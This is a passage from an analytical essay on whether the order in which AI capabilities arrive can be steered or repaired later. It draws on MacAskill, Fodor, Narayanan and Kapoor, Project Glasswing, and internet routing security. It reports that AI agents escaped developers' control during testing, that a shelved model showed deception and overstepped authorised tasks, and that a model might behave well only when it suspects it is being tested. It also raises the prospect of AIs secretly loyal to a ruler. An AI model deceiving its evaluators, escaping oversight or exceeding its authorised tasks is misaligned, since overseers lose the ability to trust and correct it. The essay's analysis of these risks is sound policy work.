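| No reliable interpretability | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Reliable interpretability, power widely shared | 8% | 7% | 15% |
| Reliable interpretability, power concentrated | 8% | 20% | 28% |

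On these figures, "interpretability first" is a good rule if power is widely shared and a slightly bad one if it is concentrated. Someone who thought AI takeover was much worse than dictatorship would want interpretability first either way. MacAskill thinks power is fairly likely to become concentrated, because an intelligence explosion could turn one country's small lead into a decisive advantage.

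None of this is a good reason to hold interpretability back. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want an institution that could change only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, and building one would require similar tools. Interpretability could also make AI-enforced treaties possible. MacAskill thinks some of these would be desirable, though not necessarily permanent ones, because they could spare both countries a war. Such a treaty could still entrench both governments against their own citizens.

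Access matters as well as timing. If courts, opposition parties and foreign inspectors could examine a government's AIs, they might discover that the AIs were secretly loyal to the president. If only the president's staff had the tools to examine them, nobody else would find out. People who worry about permanent dictatorship therefore have to add a political milestone to the three technical ones: the point at which no small group can take control of the most capable AI. They would want to reach it before interpretability becomes good enough to guarantee an AI's loyalty.

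### Intelligence sequencing

In *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, Williams (2025) makes the most direct claim that the effects of order are permanent. He compares AGI with decentralised collective intelligence (DCI), a network of semi-independent minds that solve problems together without a central controller. He expects a few powerful systems to monopolise resources and compete without limit if AGI comes first, and lasting cooperation if DCI does. He thinks either outcome becomes irreversible past a threshold, so he wants governments to delay AGI and fund decentralised research.

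He bases his case partly on an analogy with physics, comparing the arrival of AGI to phase transitions that are difficult or impossible to reverse. His example is the Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms near absolute zero. But a condensate disappears when warmed, just as steam turns back into water when it cools. Many phase transitions are reversible, so the analogy doesn't show that the arrival of AGI would be irreversible.

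Williams also offers three mathematical models. In the simplest, S is how centralised intelligence is, λ represents outside influences such as regulation, and S changes at the rate dS/dt = f(S, λ). He says that f has thresholds beyond which change becomes irreversible, but he never specifies f. If f is S(1 − S)(S − ½), a society that starts above one half becomes fully centralised and one that starts below it becomes fully decentralised. If f is λ − S, S ends up at λ wherever it starts. Both functions fit the equation, so the irreversibility comes entirely from the thresholds he assumes.

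Another model uses an equation from evolutionary game theory, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D), where x is the share of agents that cooperate, P_C is the payoff for cooperating and P_D is the payoff for competing. Williams concludes that early competition locks itself in. But if the payoffs are constant, the strategy with the higher payoff wins from any mixed starting point, and the order makes no difference. If competition has reduced cooperators to 1 per cent, and a new law then raises the payoff for cooperating to one unit above the payoff for competing, cooperators climb back to 99 per cent in about nine units of time. Lock-in requires the payoff for cooperating to rise with the number of cooperators. That may well be true of AI, but Williams needed to show that it is.

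In his network model, each newcomer joins the AGI side with a probability equal to that side's share of existing connections. If every newcomer adds one connection to the side it joins, the model is equivalent to Page's urn, with AGI and DCI in place of maroon and brown balls. If AGI starts with a 9-to-1 lead, its share stays at 90 per cent on average, so a head start tends to last. But the model produces no monopoly, and swapping the order of two arrivals doesn't affect what follows. One side would end up with practically every newcomer only if its pull grew faster than its number of connections, for example with the square of that number.

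Williams accepts that a large enough outside intervention could reverse either outcome, though he suspects it might take a major conflict. He proposes to test the theory with simulations, historical case studies and data on AI research networks, but reports no results. In reviews of the paper, Schneider (2025) agreed that the order of emergence matters, and Giacomoni (2025) wanted Williams to formalise the part of the model that describes how intelligence changes itself over time. The paper describes what permanent order effects would look like without giving much reason to expect them. Finnveden and colleagues make a stronger case because they name specific technologies that could keep a regime in place.

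### The washing-out objection

Many people who care about the distant future doubt that anything done now, short of preventing extinction, will make a predictable difference to it, because they think the effects of our actions fade over a long enough time. MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in a slot. Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of having entered one reaches 63 per cent after a thousand years.

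MacAskill also questions the exception for extinction. He thinks that if humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the cosmos at about 50 per cent. Preventing extinction therefore mostly affects which civilisation occupies this region. Calling that good for the long run requires judging that a human civilisation would be better than its replacements. Anyone who can judge that cannot dismiss all comparisons between human futures as hopeless. The same argument applies to AI takeover, because an AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own.

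The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the objection more precise in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, where he argues that nobody can justifiably expect a present action to have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now. Even if humanity secured good values over the next 10,000 years and then faced only a 1 per cent risk per million years of losing them, those values would have a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. An earlier version of his argument, which *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) disputes, suggested that the risk of catastrophe was perhaps 1 per cent per century, too high for humanity to survive a million years.

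Both calculations assume that the risk never falls. If instead each period of secure power were twice as long as the last, as in the earlier example, the leaders would have about a 6 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. The disagreement is about whether a regime can keep making itself safer. Schwitzgebel doubts that it can, because a rigid system might fail to cope with unforeseen problems and creative descendants would be hard to bind to their ancestors' values. Designing successors to share those values would address the second concern but might make the system even less able to cope with unforeseen problems.

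Schwitzgebel also argues that nobody can tell which actions would help. In his example, a nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity, but if people survive, they are frightened into cutting the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent per century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would then rise from 13.3 to 14 per cent. He uses the example to show how easy it is to invent a story in which a terrible event turns out well. The same problem arises when someone recommends an order of arrival for AI capabilities because of its effects over a billion years, since an early AI disaster might also teach people caution. Schwitzgebel is less sceptical about effects over a thousand years, and he thinks AI risk deserves attention on that scale. An effect that lasted that long would be serious even if it later faded.

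Other critics doubt that anyone could set up a permanent regime. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create and arm it. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calls this utopian because such an agreement would be close to world peace. The scenario in MacAskill's 2025 essay requires less agreement, since one country might pull ahead of the rest. Schliesser also complains that MacAskill neglects the institutions that keep values diverse. MacAskill's own example of an open-minded age, China's Hundred Schools of Thought, flourished while rival states were at war and no empire controlled them. If Schliesser is right, keeping power divided could protect the future whichever AI capability arrived first.

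Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that when power is divided, competition could lead to a future almost nobody wanted. Early farmers, for example, were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they won the wars over territory and farming spread. Assadi says a world government, strong cooperation between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent a similar outcome. Without any of these, competition might favour the same kinds of AI whichever capability came first, and the result could last indefinitely.

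In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) thinks immortality would do little to keep values fixed. Cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change. Software can also last forever, but in practice it "consistently rots". The resets and comparisons that Finnveden and colleagues describe directly address such changes, although nobody has tried them on an institution run by AI. Hanson adds that any ruler of Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept this limit, but a bad order could still last hundreds of millions of years.

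MacAskill wants humanity to spend centuries reflecting on its values before it does anything irreversible, and to limit competition in the meantime. Hanson's remaining objection is that a central power strong enough to enforce that pause could itself become the permanent regime MacAskill fears. Bostrom's proposal to use force against countries that develop nanotechnology too early carries the same risk, and so would any authority strong enough to make the whole world develop AI capabilities in a particular order.

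## The view that the order cannot be chosen, and the attempts to change it

An authority strong enough to set the order of arrival could be dangerous, but many people doubt that anyone could have that much control over technology. Some think discoveries come when they are ready, whatever funders do. Others think people could change the order in principle but don't know enough to improve it.

### Inventions that arrive when they are due

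James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence*, argues that a breakthrough happens once its prerequisites exist, and not before. His evidence is that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Shared prerequisites easily explain this pattern, which would be a strange coincidence if genius or a clever grant programme determined when discoveries came.

On this view, more funding produces new applications and small improvements, but not fundamental breakthroughs. Funding the prerequisites doesn't help either, because they have prerequisites of their own, and researchers can rarely tell which ideas a future breakthrough will need. Fodor concludes that attempts to change the relative timing of AI, nanotechnology and brain emulation will very probably fail. If he is right, spending more on interpretability probably won't make it arrive sooner either.

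Sociologists have been collecting cases of simultaneous discovery for a century. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) reports that Robert Merton's later collection contained 264 cases, and that Dean Simonton found 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand. In a 1961 paper discussed in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". Critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same discovery, according to the business-school magazine INSEAD Knowledge.

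Lists like these cannot show how common simultaneous discovery is, because they leave out everything that only one person found. In *How common is independent discovery?* (New Things Under the Sun), the economist Matt Clancy brings together studies that counted both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened on their current project, which suggests a rate of about 2.5 per cent per project if they were halfway through on average. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in a shared databank, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. For American patents, the rate was about 0.02 per cent.

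Clancy then asks how long the world would wait if a discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody will publish it in the next 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. Ideas that look important attract far more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody will publish the idea in 20 years falls to 12 per cent.

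*Is Science Inevitable?* supports the idea that attention is uneven. If discoverers worked independently and every discovery was equally likely to attract another discoverer, the number of discoverers per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large numbers almost never occur. The actual numbers follow a power law, with a few discoveries attracting many teams.

Fodor's argument is therefore strongest for advances that everybody can see are valuable. Dozens of companies want reliable AI agents, so if one of them missed an important idea, another would probably find it soon. An obscure safety technique with three people working on it is much easier to delay, and probably easier to speed up too. Clancy thinks discoveries are most fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards.

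### The order of two different inventions

Simultaneous discovery is evidence about whether a single invention would have appeared anyway, not about the order in which inventions had to appear. Bell and Gray's rival patent applications suggest that the telephone would have appeared in the 1870s without either man, but they don't show whether it had to come before the phonograph.

Suppose autonomy and interpretability are both within reach today, and each has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. Each is 88 per cent likely to arrive within 20 years, and they are equally likely to come first. If extra funding doubles the rate for interpretability, both inventions are still nearly inevitable, but r, the chance that interpretability arrives first, rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

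The order is much harder to change if autonomy comes within reach ten years earlier. There is then only a 35 per cent chance that autonomy has not yet arrived when interpretability comes within reach, so interpretability arrives first just 17 per cent of the time.

| Situation | Chance that interpretability comes first |
|---|---|
| Both within reach at the same time | 50% |
| The same, with interpretability's rate doubled | 67% |
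| Autonomy within reach ten years earlier | 17% |
| The same, with interpretability's rate doubled | 23% |
| Interpretability impossible without autonomy | 0% |

Prerequisites can fix an order, but only if they arrive far apart or if one invention needs the other. Sandberg gives examples of such dependence in *Differential Technology Development*: telescopes required clear glass, and the telegraph required electricity. But he thinks many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, which makes their order highly contingent. Vaccines, for instance, could have come before long sea voyages and prevented the great epidemics in the Americas.

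Prerequisites set the earliest possible date for an invention, but some inventions arrive much later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, and most of it remained unbuilt until 1991, although Sandberg notes that the machining of Babbage's day was probably good enough.

Discoveries described as simultaneous can be decades apart. In a passage quoted in *Revolutions in Chemistry*, Merton argued that discoveries made years apart could still be nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time". Ogburn and Thomas counted the laws of heredity as a simultaneous discovery, though Gregor Mendel published them in 1865 and three botanists found them again in 1900. *What's in a name?*, an article about a rediscovered idea in biochemistry, objects that ripe conditions cannot explain gaps of years or decades. A 35-year gap would also leave plenty of time for another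 technology to arrive first.

Merton himself thought funding could matter. Historians know who made a discovery but rarely how many others tried and failed, so Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, said that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. If funders decided that duplication was wasteful and paid for only one team, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". If cutting the number of teams can delay a discovery, adding teams can presumably bring one forward.

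A better test of Fodor's view is to compare groups of scientists who start with the same knowledge and then lose contact. If prerequisites determined everything, the groups should go on making the same discoveries. The First World War cut German and Allied scientists off from each other's journals and conferences. Clancy describes a study that found the titles of their papers became less alike with every year of the war. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it, while Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. So research can take different directions from the same starting point, though Clancy leaves open whether the two sides also missed each other's most important results.

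Some evidence also suggests that money can change which technology gets ahead. Sandberg's best peaceful example is solar power, which people supported deliberately as a substitute for fossil fuels. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. These are the small improvements that Fodor says money can buy, and enough of them can make one technology replace another. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects each sped up their technologies by at least a decade, but arms races drove both, and they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

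### Whether safety can come before the thing it makes safe

Another of Fodor's objections applies more directly to AI. To make an AI safe in advance, researchers would need to know how its goals form, how it would behave among people and how to control it. He questions whether someone who knew all this would still lack anything they needed to build it. He also knows of no major technology whose behaviour people accurately predicted, and whose safety they secured, before it existed. If he is right, AI belongs in the last row of the table.

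*Three Stories for How AGI Comes Before FAI*, an online essay, describes a similar possibility. It uses "FAI" (friendly AI) to mean superintelligent AI that does a good job of helping people. In its "roadblock story", a safe system needs every insight that an ordinary AGI needs, plus some more. Suppose the last insight for AGI arrives in year five, and the remaining safety work can only start then and takes four years. Safe AGI then becomes possible in year nine, four years after people can build AGI that isn't safe.

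The essay suggests contingency plans as a partial answer. Researchers can guess which advances might lead to AGI and plan how they would build a safe system from each combination. If a good plan cut the four years of safety work to one, AGI would still come first, but at the 5 per cent yearly risk used earlier, the total risk during the gap would fall from 18.5 per cent to 5 per cent.

Cryptography offers at least the beginnings of a counterexample to Fodor's claim about history. Large quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption. Nobody has one powerful enough yet, but Sandberg reports that Google, America's National Security Agency and others are already racing to put resistant encryption in place. They can do this because they know from mathematics what such a machine could do, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory of what goals a future AI will have.

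Fodor's argument is also about knowing how to build an AI, and developers can do a lot of work between learning that and relying on the AI to run a power grid. They build weak systems before strong ones, and they can study a model in the laboratory before they sell it. His objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that inspection tools could have arrived before any AI existed, but much less reason to doubt that they could arrive before AI agents do dangerous work. The second doubt is stronger if each new generation is so different that the old tools stop working.

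People can also know how to build something without understanding it. At a machine-learning conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht complained about batch normalisation, a popular trick for training neural networks faster. It worked very well, but researchers knew almost nothing about why. *Three Stories* calls this the "alchemy story" and suggests advancing the more interpretable kinds of AI first. If engineers can keep making progress without understanding their systems, understanding will tend to come late unless someone deliberately pursues it.

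### Knowing which technologies protect

Someone who could change the order would still have to know which technology to favour, and Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's shield against nuclear missiles would make war more likely, although such a shield sounds purely defensive. If the United States no longer feared retaliation, it would have less reason not to strike first, and the Soviet Union might respond rashly. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with superintelligent AI, or they might let companies and governments control people's minds. A vaccine can also help an attacker who denies it to the other side.

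Nielsen often hears well-informed people call a technology "obviously" defensive while others call the same technology "obviously" offensive. He has become less sure of his own view of superintelligence, and gradually came to think it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop its defences. Two people who both want defensive technologies to come first could therefore disagree about which technologies to fund.

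Even experts with strong reasons to be careful have badly misjudged how research would be used. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the research secret, and American engineers later used his book to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells this story, thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small steps or when the technology spreads slowly. For example, it was clear that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release much more energy.

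By that standard, interpretability is a hard case, because the same tools could help a safety inspector, a dictator or an engineer trying to build a more capable model. Nielsen still wants people to try to steer technology, with several independent groups repeatedly judging whether a line of work is protective.

Training from human feedback is the best-known example of safety research that also made AI more useful. People pick the better of two outputs from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). They wanted a way to give AI goals that nobody can write as a formula, and they used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

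OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same year, OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, and its success brought heavy investment into AI.

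It is harder to say how much this changed the order. Every AI company wanted models that followed instructions, so somebody would probably have found a similar method within a few years. The method also provided some of the protection its inventors wanted, because developers could use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests. But the commercial benefit came immediately, while nobody knew whether the safety benefit would last as models improved. A commenter on *Three Stories* proposed a test in which a weak learning algorithm works out what people want, and is then swapped for a much stronger one to see what the stronger one does. The worry is that a goal that is only "good enough" for a weak system will go wrong when a strong one pursues it.

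### Older attempts at delay

Governments have sometimes managed to hold a technology back. In 1995, the United Nations issued a protocol against lasers designed to blind people. The Red Cross said it was the first time since 1868 that countries had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. The protocol came into force in 1998 and has wide support. Countries have still developed lasers that dazzle soldiers or blind sensors, which may partly get around the protocol.

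A 1977 convention prohibited large-scale use of weather modification in war. Nobody has made weather modification militarily useful since, but the convention may have had little to do with that. Cloud seeding had been unreliable when the United States tried it in Vietnam, and a weapon that doesn't work is easier to give up.

American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s mostly failed. The government worried about criminals and foreign enemies, but encryption is software, and people could copy it across borders in seconds.

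Sandberg concludes from cases like these that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce the rules. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private, when people badly want it and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective.

Advanced AI fits both descriptions. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But a finished model is a set of files, and almost everyone wants one. A government might therefore be able to delay the first model with a dangerous ability but unable to stop copies from spreading.

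The number of developers matters too. If 20 companies could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 64 per cent. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic applies to speeding up protection, where it is an advantage. If 19 funders mistakenly reject a good safety project, the twentieth can still pay for it. That is a reason to put more effort into speeding up protection than into delaying dangerous capabilities.

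Nielsen is less pessimistic about bans than Bostrom was in 2002, because he thinks even a partial delay can be worth having. He compares this to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but still leave him better off. He also thinks public opposition probably stopped or considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a formal ban, by making them too expensive to develop. Some technologies also have a built-in bottleneck. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and since 2018 the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry have told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to replicate, and he thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up.

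### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to put protection first. It considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, a leap forward in hacking ability. It kept the model off general sale and gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had an equally good tool.

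The defenders had sole access for about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The public version had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the defenders kept part of their advantage as long as those safeguards worked.

Safeguards like these offer little protection once similar models are available with open weights, because anyone can then download them, run them privately and remove the restrictions. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that such models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could expect an unrestricted equivalent by October or November 2026. Open-weight developers may need longer to match its skill at exploiting software flaws,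 where Epoch AI found it was about seven months ahead of the trend in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). A rival company could also shorten the head start by releasing a similar model with weaker safeguards.

Six or seven months can be long enough to fix a flaw in a web browser that updates itself, but it is a short time to replace the control systems of a hospital or a power station. It is also much too short to change the order in the earlier example, where reliable autonomy was four years away and reliable interpretability six. Delaying autonomy by half a year would still leave it first, but would shorten the two-year gap to 18 months and, at a 5 per cent yearly risk, cut the total risk from 9.75 to 7.4 per cent.

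It is unclear how much the defenders gained from the time they had. The June review found that the model had become much better at exploiting flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, because they cannot repair one they don't know about. A working exploit helps them decide which repairs are urgent, but it is far more useful to an attacker. The public evidence in June was therefore stronger support for keeping the model away from attackers than for expecting defenders to achieve much with it. Judging the programme properly would require knowing how many serious flaws its members repaired before June that they would otherwise have missed.

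In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model for a different reason. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Bostrom had warned that testing helps only if developers are willing to act on a failed test, and OpenAI did so despite having strong competitors.

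OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new Astra. It says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases generally. These requirements put a safety test before deployment. The test can catch a bad model, but it can't verify that a model is safe, because a sufficiently deceptive model might behave well if it suspected it was being tested.

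Both episodes count against the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. They are weaker evidence that anyone could delay AI long enough to reverse a large gap. A company acting alone can keep an ability scarce only until somebody else offers it. For hacking, Epoch AI estimates that this would take six or seven months, even if every other leading company cooperated. Closing a two-year gap by delay alone would require a delay more than three times as long. Either the developers of open-weight models would have to wait as well, under a law or a voluntary accord, or the inspection tools would have to arrive sooner.

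## The view that mistakes of order can be repaired later

Delay would matter much less if people could make AI agents safe after putting them to work. Many older technologies became safe that way. In the early decades of the car, people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety, and today's standards took more than a century to develop. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all competed at the expense of safety for a time. They stopped once regulators made them bear the cost of the harm they caused.

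Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use these examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It is probably the best-known argument that people can deal with AI's dangers as they appear. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They expect the world to have decades to adjust, because AI's effects depend on people changing how they work.

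People who wait for a failure also know what they are fixing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many observers had expected people to manipulate elections with AI, which had not happened. But the harm from chatbots that flatter their users took most observers by surprise. A government that had prepared only for election manipulation would not have been ready for it.

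### Four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes. Invention is developing a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which its use spreads, which may require new laws or a different kind of company. With electricity, these processes were decades apart. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

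Suppose, as before, that reliable autonomy is four years away and reliable interpretability is six. If the companies that run power grids take five years after autonomy arrives to hand anything important to agents, they do so in year nine, three years after the inspection tools arrive. They would then have those tools before they relied on agents, even though autonomy was developed first and nobody had to delay anything.

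Users with the most at stake tend to adopt AI most slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Caution did not protect those hospitals, though, because the fault was discovered only after they had started using the tool.

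For failures that get through, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, help defenders get good AI tools and require companies to report accidents. They prefer this to limiting who can have powerful AI, because such a limit fails all at once if somebody steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one. Their essay does not cover military AI. They also acknowledged that people might adopt AI for important tasks too fast for regulators to react, which would weaken their argument, but as of 2025 they had seen no example of this.

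### The authors' second thoughts

In May 2026, the evidence supported the economic side of the argument. American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety. He thought AI was unusual because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers.

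The Knight First Amendment Institute's reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), acknowledged that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers. A hospital might take years to approve an AI system that a criminal can start using immediately. Protection has to come from resilience instead, and the reply admitted that governments had done little to build it. Strengthening thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

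In September, after agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their developers' control, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) listed their own mistakes in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at particular skills, such as hacking. They had also paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. This last mistake is the most serious for the repair view, because a power company's reluctance to adopt agents does not protect anyone from an agent that gets onto the internet during a test.

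They still think the year supported what they call the continuity hypothesis, that AI's faults become apparent while they are small. The agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a more critical account of the same months. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, the company disclosed it only at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied. A company can evidently know about a fault for some time before anyone who might force it to act finds out.

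In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. Critics at the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, deny both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling it without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. This is awkward for a strategy of repair, which works best when errors are small.

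### Securing the internet afterwards

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Past repairs are useful evidence only if AI shares whatever made them possible. The internet is a good case for studying what made repair possible, because its engineers connected the world's computers first and secured the connections later, with very different results in two parts of the system.

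Web pages originally travelled as plain text, so anybody along the route could read or alter them. HTTPS encrypts the page and uses a certificate to check that the site is genuine. Browsers have supported it since the mid-1990s, but most sites did not use it for two decades. PPC Land's *Chrome enforces secure connections by default in October 2026* reports that HTTPS covered about 30 to 45 per cent of page visits in Chrome in 2015, and 95 to 99 per cent by around 2020.

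Then progress largely stopped. Google (2025) wrote that doing nothing "would allow this risk to persist indefinitely", so it planned to make Chrome warn people before they open an unencrypted public site. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026* reported that more than a billion users were scheduled to get the warnings in April 2026 and everyone else by October. In early trials, fewer than 3 per cent of page visits set off a warning.

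Routing has taken longer to fix. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to share which internet addresses they can reach, and they originally accepted this information without checking it. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing its own route to YouTube's addresses. Other networks passed the announcement on, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

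The repair is a system of signed records known as RPKI. Whoever holds a block of addresses publishes a record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. In October 2026, 18 years after the YouTube failure, these records covered 70 per cent of routes, up from 54 per cent a year earlier, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026). The records do not stop every attack. If a record is too broad, an attacker can pass the check by posing as the authorised network, according to the monitoring site *Norway RPKI*.

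A newer kind of record, ASPA, helps networks check the path a route takes as well as where it ends. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted 4,139 ASPA records on 16 November 2026, about 90 more than a week earlier. IPinfo lists more than 52,000 networks with the older kind of record. At 90 a week, ASPA records would take about another ten years to reach that number.

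Load on the routing system explains little of this delay. Domain Brief's *RPKI verursacht weniger als ein Prozent der BGP-Updates* describes a study of more than eleven years of data, in which changes in RPKI accounted for less than 1 per cent of routing updates. Incentives explain more of the delay. A bank that turns on HTTPS protects its own customers at once, whatever other sites do. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away in 2015, and a handful of browser makers put pressure on the owners of millions of sites by labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure".

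A route record does nothing until other networks check it. A network that checks records has to run extra software and may cut its customers off from a legitimate site whose owner made a mistake, while much of the benefit goes to the holder of the addresses. Some networks can't publish records for the addresses they use because they lease them from someone else, who would have to publish the records for them. No company has as much power over networks as browser makers have over websites.

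Partial adoption of encryption also gave more protection than partial adoption of route checks. If half of all visits are to encrypted sites, encryption protects half of all visits. If half of routes have records and half of networks check them, and the two are unrelated, the checks stop a false announcement in only a quarter of cases.

| Share who have adopted | Web visits that encryption protects | Cases in which route checks work |
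|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% |

Large networks that check routes against the published records also protect the smaller networks behind them, so routing probably does better than this in practice. But the first networks to publish records had very little to gain. The repair also needs upkeep. *Your Router Trusts Its Validator. But Who's Watching the Validator?* (2026) warns that when the chain from the published records to a network's routers breaks, it often breaks silently.

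### Conditions for repair

In both cases people could see the failures and survive them, and fixing them eventually cost less than living with them. If AI capabilities arrived in a bad order, people could repair the mistake under the same conditions.

The insecure connections that remained on the web were harder to notice than the YouTube outage, which was obvious to anyone who tried to watch a video. As PPC Land explains, some sites open an unencrypted connection and immediately redirect the visitor to an encrypted one. An attacker can interfere before the redirect, and the visitor never sees a warning.

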